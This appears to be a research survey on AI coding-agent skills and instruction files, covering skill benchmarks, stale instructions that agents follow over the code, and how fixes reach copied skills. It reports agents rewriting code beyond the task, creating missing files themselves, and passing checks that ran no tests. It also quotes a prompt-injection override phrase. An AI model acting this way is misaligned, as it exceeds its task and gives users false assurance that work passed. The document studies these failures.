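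Cao and colleagues suspect that SkillHub's scores barely distinguish better skills from worse ones. They also note that neither marketplace tests whether a skill works in projects other than the one it was written for. But SkillNet's few Poor ratings for executability mostly went to skills with missing scripts or incomplete commands. Hobson later found the same kind of fault in 115 skills of the wshobson/agents catalog.

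A faulty skill could score well if the rater only looks at the text. In *SkillCT*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score skills on nine qualities, three of which they compute from the text alone. These three scores count elements such as prerequisites and code examples, measure repetition, and measure how many words the description shares with the instructions. An invented command wouldn't lower any of them. A fourth score rewards skills for which four different models choose the same tools and commands. If a skill tells all four to run `react-codeshift`, they will probably all choose it. Even so, Sun and colleagues report that agents completed more tasks with skills revised to raise these scores, so the scores do carry some information about usefulness.

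### Running an agent with and without a skill

Comparing runs with and without a skill shows whether the agent would have succeeded without it. The results also depend on the model and the agent software that runs it.

#### Skills chosen for the task

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 setups on 87 tasks in eight fields. Each task came with skills suited to it. Every setup tried every task three times with the skills and three times without, and a program checked the answers. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 setups improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

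The largest gains came from specialized procedures that the agents didn't use on their own. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they mostly made up a statistical method, and 1.9% of runs passed. With a skill that specified the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies and the functions for fitting it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

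This is good evidence that skills can help a lot, but it overstates what a typical skill does. Li and colleagues used skills from the top quarter of a quality scale. These averaged 10.1 points out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. They also rejected proposed tasks if the skills made no measurable difference, which builds part of the gain into the test. They call the result an optimistic scenario.

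Li and colleagues also had three setups write their own skills and then use them. The pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill. Poorly written instructions were only part of the problem. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never looked at the skill. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up the attempt writing the skill before it had produced an answer.

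Wrong content did cause some failures. For a task about a 3D scan, one generated skill stated firmly that the measurements were in millimeters, and the agent that followed it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-chosen skill warned against that assumption. However, Li and colleagues changed the checking program ten days later to accept the millimeter reading too, so the error may have been less clear-cut than it looked.

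#### Popular skills

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, took 98 programming skills from a marketplace leaderboard and had a model write ten tasks for each, based on the skill's stated purpose. They ran every task once with the skill and once without it in each of four setups: Codex with GPT-5.4-mini or Kimi K2.6, and Claude Code with Kimi K2.6 or Haiku 4.5. Across the 3,920 pairs of runs, the agents passed an average of 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and the other 92 had no significant effect.

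The most useful skill, viper-configuration, raised the score from 59.6% to 77.3%. It contained instructions to use a standard library for reading a program's settings. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill and in 20 of the 40 runs without it. Without the skill, they often wrote their own inferior version. The most harmful skill, asyncio-patterns, lowered the score from 83.2% to 66.2%.

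The 92 skills with no significant effect may still be useful, because ten tasks per skill may be too few to detect an effect, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The six significant results may also be due to chance. At the 5% threshold, 98 skills with no effect at all could yield about five such results. The evidence for viper-configuration is more convincing than that comparison suggests, because the skill helped in all four setups and the runs show why.

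Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, reanalyzed the data for each skill in each setup separately. Five of these combinations had counted as helpful, but none passed a standard correction for running many tests at once. However, the correction is hard to pass with ten tasks. If a skill improved all ten, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be 2/1,024, or about 0.002. At least 16 of the 392 combinations would have to do that well for any to pass. In SkillsBench, which has 18 comparisons per task, 21 of 87 skills passed.

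*OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested skills for making slides, websites, posters, charts and reports. It compared ten models with and without 30 frequently downloaded skills, on 677 tasks generated from real websites, documents and datasets. Many of the skills did no better than using no skill, although runs with skills generally used three to five times as many tokens. On a five-point scale, slides made without a skill averaged 4.04. Slides made with the skill ppt-master averaged 4.27 and those made with Anthropic's skill averaged 4.20, but three of the six presentation skills scored slightly below 4.04. Only one of the four poster skills scored higher than using no skill. AI judges gave many of these scores, so small differences may reflect the judges' biases.

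In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the most useful comparison, because they tested downloaded and hand-picked skills on the same tasks. They used the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill. For each task, they had a model choose the five most relevant alternatives from 37,596 public skills with at least 100 downloads. They ran each task three times with each skill and three times without any. The last column in the table averages the results for the five alternatives.

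| Setup | No skill | SkillsBench's own skill | Downloaded skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 16.5% |

The downloaded skills helped the first two setups, though less than the hand-picked ones. They made almost no difference for Qwen, given that a single run's result can change a no-skill figure by 1.4 points. A relevant skill could still fail to help with the hard part of a task. For a task about cleaning up laboratory results, the model first chose a medical unit converter that required the units as input, but working out the units was much of the problem.

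A large library of skills gave similarly mixed results. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents access to 10,000 selected open-source skills, with a separate step that recommended a few for each task. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.2 improved by 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 mini by 4.0, but GPT-5.5 scored 1.7 points lower.

### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between the 16.6-point gain in SkillsBench and the 0.3-point gain in SWE-Skills-Bench probably comes from the choice of skills and tasks. SkillsBench kept good skills and tasks on which they mattered. SWE-Skills-Bench tested ordinary programming, which models have seen a lot of in training. Even within SkillsBench, the gain was smaller in software engineering (11.6 points) than in natural science (28.8 points).

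The tests also differ in whether the agent read the skill. Han and colleagues loaded it into the agent's context at the start. Ying and colleagues first left skills where an agent could find them, as an ordinary user would, and the agents opened them in only about 48% of cases. Telling the agents to use the skill raised this to 94%, so the researchers did that for the main comparison. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which proposes a design for a new test, similarly criticizes earlier work in which agents mostly received the right skill and had no memory of previous jobs. An average from such tests is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with a folder of a hundred skills copied from a catalog.

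Results from the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that an earlier study used 86 SkillsBench tasks and the current version has 87, but only 79 appear in both, and some of those have changed.

A skill that works in one setup often does nothing in another because the second agent already does what the skill recommends. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the project's testing tools before starting in four of ten tasks without Han and colleagues' vitest-unit-testing skill and in all ten with it, which raised its score by 41 points. The other three setups installed the tools in nine or ten tasks even without the skill, and it had no consistent effect on them.

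An agent also has to be able to carry out a skill's advice. Cheng and colleagues describe an exam-scheduling task that DeepSeek in Codex solved in all three attempts without skills. When given skills that recommended integer programming, a more demanding mathematical method, DeepSeek ran out of time on all three attempts. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same skills, including one run in which its solver also failed and it switched to a simpler method. This is why weaker models don't always gain the most from skills. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the weakest model without skills and also gained the least from them.

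Some of the statistics suggesting that a skill's effect depends on the setup could reflect random variation. Han and colleagues found that a skill's effect in one setup was nearly uncorrelated with its effect in another, and that with Kimi K2.6 the effects of 40 skills changed sign between Codex and Claude Code. If most skills do almost nothing, random variation between single runs would produce the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues report that the same skills helped some setups and hurt others on 32 of 87 tasks. They ran each task three times, which reduces the effect of chance, but with nine setups a few lucky or unlucky runs could still put a task in this group. The individual cases are stronger evidence, because the agents' steps show how the setup changed a skill's effect.

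### Expert roles, tips, threats and "think step by step"

People copied prompt advice long before skills existed, and much of it now appears inside skills. The invented release-notes skill, for example, opens with "You are a world-class technical writer." A group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested several such tricks in its Prompting Science Reports, which began in 2025. The reports mainly use GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the group asked every question many times with each version of the prompt.

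In the first report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times per prompt. Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, with no general benefit. Their third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), tested offers of a tip and threats, which Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said tend to improve models' performance. Neither generally had a significant effect on accuracy, though the wording again changed results on individual questions unpredictably.

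That pattern may explain how the advice spread. People who add a tip to one prompt and get a better answer have seen a real improvement, and they are more likely to post about it than people who get a worse answer.

The fourth report, *Playing Pretend* (2025), by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, tested expert roles on six models. Telling a model it was an expert in the subject of the question didn't significantly improve accuracy, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it it was a layperson or a small child often reduced accuracy. The report measured only whether answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether the line about the technical writer improves the style of release notes.

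"Think step by step" is different because it used to work very well. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. By the time of Wharton's second report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), many models reasoned in steps without being asked. The instruction still gave older kinds of models a small average improvement, though it sometimes made them miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Models designed for reasoning gained little or nothing and took longer to answer. The instruction is now stale for those models, but because the change was in the models, nothing in the user's project would reveal it.

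All of these models are now well behind the best available. Neither these results nor the older success stories behind the advice can show how a tip or an expert role affects a current model.

### When wide use is evidence of quality

Experienced programmers can reasonably object that a skill with thousands of users should have fewer faults, because so many people have had the chance to find them. They trust widely used software more than obscure software for the same reason, and they're usually right. Eric Raymond made this argument for open-source software in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), where he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

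The tests above don't refute this, because none of them compared popular skills with unpopular ones. Han and colleagues used a leaderboard, Ying and colleagues picked heavily downloaded skills, and Cheng and colleagues required at least 100 downloads. The tests show that a popular skill may not help, but it could still be more likely to help than a random one. Sampling skills across the whole range of download counts and testing them on the same tasks could show whether it is.

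Heavy use is better evidence that a skill is sound when users' bad experiences are more likely to lead to corrections. As an invented example, suppose a skill has a fault and each use has a 1% chance of getting it fixed. After 500 independent uses, the chance that the fault is still there is 0.7%. If each use has only a 0.01% chance of getting it fixed, the fault has a 95% chance of remaining. Five hundred uses are therefore strong evidence against a fault with the 1% correction rate, but almost no evidence against one with the 0.01% rate.

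Users have to notice the failure first. They will notice if an agent stops with an error, but a skill like asyncio-patterns just makes results worse on average. A user who never runs the same task without the skill has nothing to compare the results with, and may blame the model or the difficulty of the task.

Users then have to connect the failure to the skill, which is harder than connecting a crash to a software package. Liu and colleagues built a system that splits each run into smaller jobs and attributes each outcome to the skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment. Most users have only a long record of the agent's steps, which they may not read.

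The complaint also has to either reach someone who can change the skill or at least make the skill less popular. Install counts rarely show a drop in popularity, because they don't go down when people uninstall the skill. People who copied the skill by hand may not know whom to tell.

Finally, the users' experience has to apply to the next person. Even a thousand satisfied users are weak evidence of how well a skill will work with a different model or after the skill has been changed. The users' agents also have to be using the skill. In Ying and colleagues' first test, agents left it unopened about half the time, and anyone counting installs and complaints would mistake those runs for successful uses.

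Even the false `react-codeshift` command spread for three months, though using it should have exposed the error. Eriksen found it by searching for unregistered package names, not from a complaint by one of the skill's users.

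## Why agents act on instructions that are wrong

The `react-codeshift` command was wrong from the start, and for three months every attempt to run it failed. Many other faulty instructions were correct when written, and an agent can follow them without getting an error. Suppose a Python project's instruction file contains the line "Use print() for progress messages" because the code did that at the time. The team later switches to logging, a more flexible way to record messages, but doesn't update the file. An agent adding a feature then finds an instruction to use print and a dozen modules that use logging. In recent experiments, agents usually followed a stale instruction if their task involved it, even after reading code that contradicted it.

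Instructions go out of date in well-run projects too. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to React 19. For the next 13 days, a skill in its repository still listed the version as 18 and advised agents not to use the newer version's patterns. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026), a developer's account of building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code, identifies outdated documents as the main way the project's instructions failed. In one case, an agent calculated combat damage from data fields that an earlier change had replaced. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake.

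### How common stale lines are

Many teams write these files once and leave them alone. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 441 private repositories at 27 companies and found that 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. Only 217 of the repositories had such files, which included skills and saved commands as well as instruction files. Public projects seem to update their instruction files more often. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 100 popular projects had an instruction file with only one commit, although all 24 projects had remained active.

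An instruction file that nobody has changed can still be right. To find lines that had become wrong, *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) used a program to pick out the names of functions, files and other parts of the code from instruction files in 356 public repositories. The program flagged a name as stale if the code contained it when someone first committed the instruction file but no longer did. It flagged at least one name in 82 repositories (23.0%).

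The 23.0% figure is rough. One of the researchers checked 50 flagged names by hand and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. The program also missed any reference added after the first version of the file. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the figure as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

The chance that an individual line is stale is much lower than 23.0%. The program flagged only 1.27% of the 18,048 references it could check, but the average repository had about 50 such references, so even this low rate leaves many repositories with at least one flagged. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) found a similarly low rate for statements about where files and folders are, estimating that 2.2% of the 41,090 it checked in 3,346 open-source projects were wrong. Slightly more than half of those errors had been there from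 the start.

Ghimire and Damian also followed correct statements through each project's history to see what happened when a path disappeared. Developers or their agents removed or corrected 61% of the statements that became stale, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The other 39% were still in the files when the study ended, and half of these had been wrong for at least 59 days. People seem to either fix a stale line immediately or not notice it. Nearly all the other lines are correct, so an agent is usually right to follow the file, and the few wrong lines don't stand out.

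### How an instruction comes to outrank the code

Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behavior to how each text reaches the model. "Use print()" describes the code as it was when the instruction was written, but it is phrased as a command and stays the same when the code changes. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message ahead of the user's request. The preamble it adds, that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written", is much stronger than Anthropic's documentation, which describes the file as context. Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, but without the emphatic preamble. The code reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a file.

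AI companies train models to prioritize instructions by source when those from the system prompt, the developer, the user and tools conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. One of its main purposes is to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that an agent will read. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained models in 2024 to follow lower-priority instructions that are compatible with higher-priority ones and ignore those that conflict. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, built new training tasks for the same purpose. Training on them raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of this behavior from 84.1% to 94.1%.

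On this account, training a model to resist attackers' hidden commands also makes it more likely to follow the stale line. A module that uses logging contains no hidden command, but the model has learned to give less weight to anything that arrives through that channel. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of 12 models on coding tasks, offers some support. Overall, the models prioritized rules in system prompts, project files and user messages over rules in tool and skill descriptions. However, the test only compared rules with other rules. Training a model to ignore hidden commands doesn't necessarily teach it to discount ordinary code, so this step of the explanation needs separate evidence.

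### Forty projects with outdated files

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as print or logging. The existing code consistently used one, and the instruction file called for the other. Across the projects, the instruction files called for each convention about as often as the code used it, so a model's own preferences couldn't explain the overall result.

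Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project twice as it stood and twice with an extra instruction, for a total of 320 runs. The instruction was a sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. Under the added instruction, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and list each inconsistency in its final reply.

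| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that named the conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
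| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, with the sentence | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the stale file. Claude Code had seen the evidence, since it named the conflict in all but one of its final replies. In one reply, it listed four existing modules and said that they "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Only two kinds of choice, about money and configuration, followed the file less than half the time.

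Although asked only for a new feature, Codex CLI sometimes also changed the old code to match the file. The 20 runs in which it did so removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. Xu and Wu then restored the project's original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a defined list of column names with plain text values, as AGENTS.md prescribed, and the tests could no longer find the list.

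With the extra sentence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the tests passed in every run. The stale files hadn't changed, so the agents were able to follow the code despite them. The result is weaker evidence for the channel explanation, because an explicit rule about which source to follow would probably work under other explanations too. For example, a model might read "Use print()" as the team's decision about new code, as a new employee might, whichever channel it came through. A better test would deliver the same line through different channels.

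### A correct standard, a wrong one and none

An earlier experiment comes close to that test. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a file of coding rules called STYLE.md and working code that broke some or all of the rules. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the file wherever it conflicted with the code, even when the file called for worse code. For example, they followed it when it called for storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, instead of as whole cents.

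Coding agents don't load STYLE.md automatically, so its rules probably reached the model as tool output, just as the code did. If so, a difference in channel can't fully explain why the document prevailed. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the reason was its authority, its form or the order in which the agents read the files.

The study also compared a correct standard, a wrong one and none at all, with ten trials of each and 3,385 decisions in total. The agents wrote the better form every time when the standard matched good existing code, never when the standard called for the worse form, and in 33% of decisions when they had only the code to go by.

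Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated conventions file is better than leaving it in place. That is true of their test, in which every contested rule in the wrong standard was bad, but most lines in real files are correct. If the experiment's percentages carried over to a file with one outdated rule out of ten, an agent would make the right decision 90% of the time with the file as it is, 33% with no file, and 93% with only the outdated rule deleted. Deleting the whole file would be better than keeping it only if more than two thirds of its rules were wrong.

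Denisov-Blanch and colleagues provide some indirect support for keeping AI configuration files. They looked at open-source projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent. After the projects adopted it, a measure of code complexity rose 53% in those without configuration files and 27% in those with them. Careful teams may be more likely to write such files, so the difference doesn't show that the files helped.

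Another experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues suggests that many agents won't stop and ask when they meet a contradiction, at least when they run unattended. The researchers removed every value that a task depended on, and the agent reported that it couldn't proceed in only 17 of 46 runs. Claude Opus in Claude Code did so every time, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did. In the other 29 runs, the agents carried on without the values, and three times Claude Haiku created the missing file itself.

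### When the file is right and the code is behind

Xu and Wu's sentence is easy to add, and it works even if nobody has found the stale line. But in all 40 of their projects the file was outdated and following the code was always right, so the experiment can't measure how often the sentence would do harm when the code is out of date.

Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that existing code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written. Some of the rules described what a team wanted its code to become. One file banned MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The code still imported MUI in 132 places, which fell to 74 by the end of the study. An agent that gave existing code precedence over the rule might well use MUI for the next screen and set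 the migration back.

Xu and Wu suggest that models should learn to tell rules from descriptions. An agent should follow a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" whatever the code looks like, but it can check a description such as "We use print for progress messages" against the code. "Use print()" could be either. If every module uses logging, the team may have moved to logging and forgotten to update the instruction file, or it may have just decided to move away from logging and written that down first. The repository's history would often show which changed last, but "Use print()" doesn't include an instruction to check it.

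The request to list inconsistencies is useful in both situations, because a person can then decide which source is out of date. Xu and Wu didn't test the request separately from the precedence rule. For planned changes, Ghimire and Damian recommend that the file state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change, so an agent doesn't have to guess.

### Three stale lines from real projects

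Xu and Wu wrote their own stale files, whereas Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, found three stale lines in active open-source projects. One gave a command for running tests, one named the file that held a piece of code, and one described the steps for adding a component. All three had been correct until the code moved, and they stayed in their instruction files through later edits, 13 in one case.

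The researchers created 22 tasks by introducing bugs into the projects. They ran each task with the stale line left in, corrected or removed, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, for 732 runs in total. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
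| Location of a piece of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. With the test command, for example, they succeeded in 79 of 80 runs under all three conditions. Sonnet seemed to need more tool calls with the stale command, about 7.8 per run compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. This comparison was exploratory, and the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

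Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. Without the test command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests, and its runs took as many calls as those with the stale command. Without the steps for adding a component, agents still went to the old folder in 20 runs, apparently guessing its location from the project's layout.

#### How a failed check looked like success

The stale command was `pytest tests/ifds`, but the tests had moved to another folder. pytest, a program that runs Python tests, found nothing at the old location, ran no tests and returned an error code. However, the agents usually shortened the output by passing it to a second program, such as `tail`, which prints only the last few lines:

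```
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

When programs run in a chain like this, the shell (the program that executes typed commands) normally reports only whether the last one succeeded. `tail` had worked, so the shell reported success, and Claude Code didn't mark the call as an error. In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call of this kind ran no tests. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, such a call was the first check after the bug fix.

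The output usually still included a message that no tests had run, although in 16 runs Haiku's command discarded error messages as well. In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path for the tests or the component, the agent later reached the right place, typically within two more calls. But an agent that relied only on the reported status would have told its user that the fix had passed its tests.

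#### Why the line stayed wrong

In the 732 runs, no agent corrected an instruction file or suggested correcting the stale line. The prompt contained only a bug report, so changing those files was outside the task. Haiku sometimes pointed out other outdated passages and wrote that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug.

Users often wouldn't have learned of the problem either. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the outdated path. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually ran the stale command to check its fix, and so it mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vague, Sonnet ran the command earlier, to reproduce the bug, and never mentioned the folder in its final reply. So Claude Code may not generally report stale lines, even though it named nearly every conflict in Xu and Wu's projects.

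A stale test command can therefore add a little work to session after session while every task still succeeds, so the maintainer has no reason to suspect the command.

### Why the results differ

In one study, agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of choices, while in another, one of the stale lines was never used. Both studies used Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, so differences between models don't explain this. The main reason is probably that the tasks in the first study required what the file described, while those in the second didn't require what the line described.

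Xu and Wu designed each feature so that the agent had to make the choices covered by the file. To add a progress message, for example, an agent has to print it, log it or use some other method, so the stale line was relevant every time. Mehtiyev and colleagues used bugs whose fixes might or might not involve the stale line. Agents ran the tests at the end of every fix, and they used the stale test command almost as consistently as they followed the stale conventions. None of the bugs required the file whose location was out of date, so the agents had no reason to look for it.

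The steps for adding a component show the same effect within a single case. When the bug report named only the general area, the agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function, they went there in 16 of 40. Most of those 16 were Sonnet runs, in which the agent searched the old folder even though the report also gave the function's current location.

When an instruction points to a missing folder, the agent soon has to find the right one, and the finished code is usually unaffected. But if the instruction is an outdated convention, such as using print, the code still works, so the agent has no further reason to reconsider. That code stays in the project, where later agents may read it as an example.

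None of the three experiments tested a stale skill. A skill might carry less weight than an instruction file when the two conflict, because *Harness-IF* found that agents ranked skill descriptions lower and because an agent opens the body of a skill only when it needs it. But a lower rank matters only if something else in the context contradicts the skill. Xu and Wu note that agents will follow directions in a tool's output, such as next steps suggested in an error message, if they have no other instructions. A skill for an unfamiliar job may be the only guidance the agent has, and the agent could then follow a mistake in it despite the skill's lower rank.

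## Whether a correction at the source reaches the copies

When an author corrects a shared skill, every project that copied it by hand keeps the mistake until someone fixes that copy too. Two studies suggest that only about a fifth of copies receive later changes to their source. Some missed changes don't matter, because many aren't corrections and some copies differ for good reasons.

### What has to happen

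In the invented release-notes example, suppose the skill's author replaces `git log --since-last-tag` with a command that works. For the fix to reach another project, someone has to know that the project has a copy, know which skill and version it came from, find out that the source has changed, and apply the change.

A folder copied by hand lacks the declared dependency that would supply most of this information. The author has no list of copies, so can't warn anyone. The project's members may not know they have the skill, especially if it was copied along with a hundred others.

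If nobody has edited the copy, the corrected file can simply replace it. If the copy has changed too, it helps to have the original version that both files started from. *Managing AI agent skills at scale* (2026), a developer's account of a skill installer, gives this as the reason for recording the exact source commit. Suppose a team added a fifth step to its copy of a release-notes skill while the author corrected step 1. Comparing the two current files shows both differences but not who made which. Comparing each file with the original shows that the author changed step 1 and the team added step 5, so the team can keep both changes.

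Recording a copy's source doesn't ensure that anyone will use that record to update the copy. GitHub links each fork to its original and offers a button for fetching new changes, but fetching is still the slowest step in spreading a change. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced 33,767 commits from the day they were written until they reached the last fork that adopted them. Waiting for forks to fetch the change accounted for 72.9% of that time. Half of the commits reached the last adopting fork within about three days, but one in ten took more than 50.

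### How often skill copies follow their source

Using the dated copy network, Seddik found that only 20.9% of copied skills followed a later edit of their source.

A snapshot misses most of the copies that were updated, so dates are needed to count them. Suppose ten projects copy version 1 of a skill, the author publishes version 2, and two of the projects update. A later snapshot shows eight projects with version 1 and two with version 2. Those two look like new adopters, and only their histories show that they once had version 1. Seddik found that a snapshot understates the update rate 3.3-fold, which implies that a snapshot would have shown about 6%.

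The 20.9% figure depends on identifying the right source, and Seddik's method matched the installer's record in only about a quarter of the cases where one existed. If the method attributes a skill to a catalog when the project copied it from a colleague, it can count the catalog's later edits as missed even though the project never used the catalog. The true rate may therefore be higher.

Data from Gao and colleagues, who matched copies to a registry by name and text, suggest a similar rate. Of 1,295 copies that nobody had edited since adoption, 40.2% had missed at least one update to their source. Of another 689 copies that had local edits and a changed source, 62.3% had diverged from the updated source. Overall, about 260 of the 1,210 copies with an updated source, or 21%, had kept up with it.

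This close agreement is partly luck. With Gao and colleagues' 99% similarity cutoff, a copy could miss a one-line fix and still match its source, while a copy that included the fix but kept larger local changes would count as different.

#### Changes that reach every copy

Seddik also measured consistency without identifying a source. For each week, Seddik grouped the repositories that held exactly the same version of a skill, then checked whether they all moved to the same next version when the skill changed. They did so in only 11.1% of changes. Looking over longer periods didn't raise the figure, so slow updating probably doesn't explain why it is low. Only 4.0% of the groups that Seddik followed over time ever changed consistently.

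This test is much stricter than asking whether one copy followed. If each copy independently had a 20.9% chance of following, a change would reach two copies only 4.4% of the time. The test also counts a private adjustment in one repository as a change that failed to reach the others. The 11.1% therefore doesn't mean that 89% of corrections fail to spread.

Seddik found that the odds of a consistent change were 3.32 times higher when the copies had a single owner, after adjusting for the size of the group, the agent platform and the skill's content. If a change had a 10% chance of reaching every copy under several owners, it would have about a 27% chance under one. A person who owns all the copies is more likely to know where they are and can edit each one, but still has to remember to do it.

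Programmers have the same trouble with copied code inside a single system. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2017) reports Krinke's earlier finding that only half of the copied passages in several open-source systems changed consistently. Few of the others became consistent later, so a copy that misses a change at first seems unlikely to get it later.

### What else comes with a new version

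Replacing an old copy with the latest version brings in everything the author has changed, not just the correction. Seddik found that modified copies gained instructions to run commands more often than they lost them. The gain came from adopting another version of the skill, since the owners' own edits added and removed these instructions about equally often. A team that updates a skill to get a corrected file path may therefore also give its agent new commands to run.

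*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,126 sets of changes that people had made to skills in forks of six popular repositories. It found that 18.6% of them added text matching a security-sensitive pattern, such as a reference to credentials or a network request. When Seddik compared adapted skills with the exact versions their owners had copied, most of these added lines replaced similar content, so much of what looks like a new capability was already in the skill in another form.

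### Copied files in open-source software

People copied source files between projects long before skills existed, and they rarely recorded where the files came from. In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) searched a 0.1% sample of commits for files whose exact contents had already appeared in another project. Of the 690,500 copy events, only 4.3% had a record of the file's origin, and only 2.0% had a record that also identified the version.

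About 29% of these events were coincidences or generated files, but excluding them raises the documented share only to about 5.5%. The automated search also missed some records. When one of the researchers checked 50 events without a detected origin, 12% had a usable one. If that held for the whole sample, the true share would be around 15%, but 50 events are too few to be sure.

The material was a median of 155 days old when someone copied it, and 38.5% of events involved material more than a year old. He and colleagues call these sources stale, but an old file can still be current. If the original hasn't changed for a year, a copy made today contains year-old text that matches the latest version.

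To see whether fixes reached the copies, He and colleagues examined a separate set of 17,314 commits that had copied files with known security flaws. In 47% of cases, the exact corrected file later appeared in the project that had the copy. In 84%, someone later changed the vulnerable file. The real repair rate probably lies between these figures, because the lower one misses manual fixes and the higher one includes unrelated edits. The median delay was 640 days where He and colleagues could date both the original fix and the later change to the copy.

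Some maintainers are much faster. GDAL, a library for geographic data, updated its copy of the image library LibTIFF three days after a security fix. But the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL.

#### The zlib flaw in PointCloudLibrary

PointCloudLibrary, software for processing 3D scans, contained a copy of the compression library zlib. In September 2016, zlib's Mark Adler removed a small optimization that broke a rule of the C programming language and could have unpredictable effects. According to *Remove offset pointer optimization in inftrees.c* (Adler, 2016), a security audit had recommended the change, which replaced ten lines with eight.

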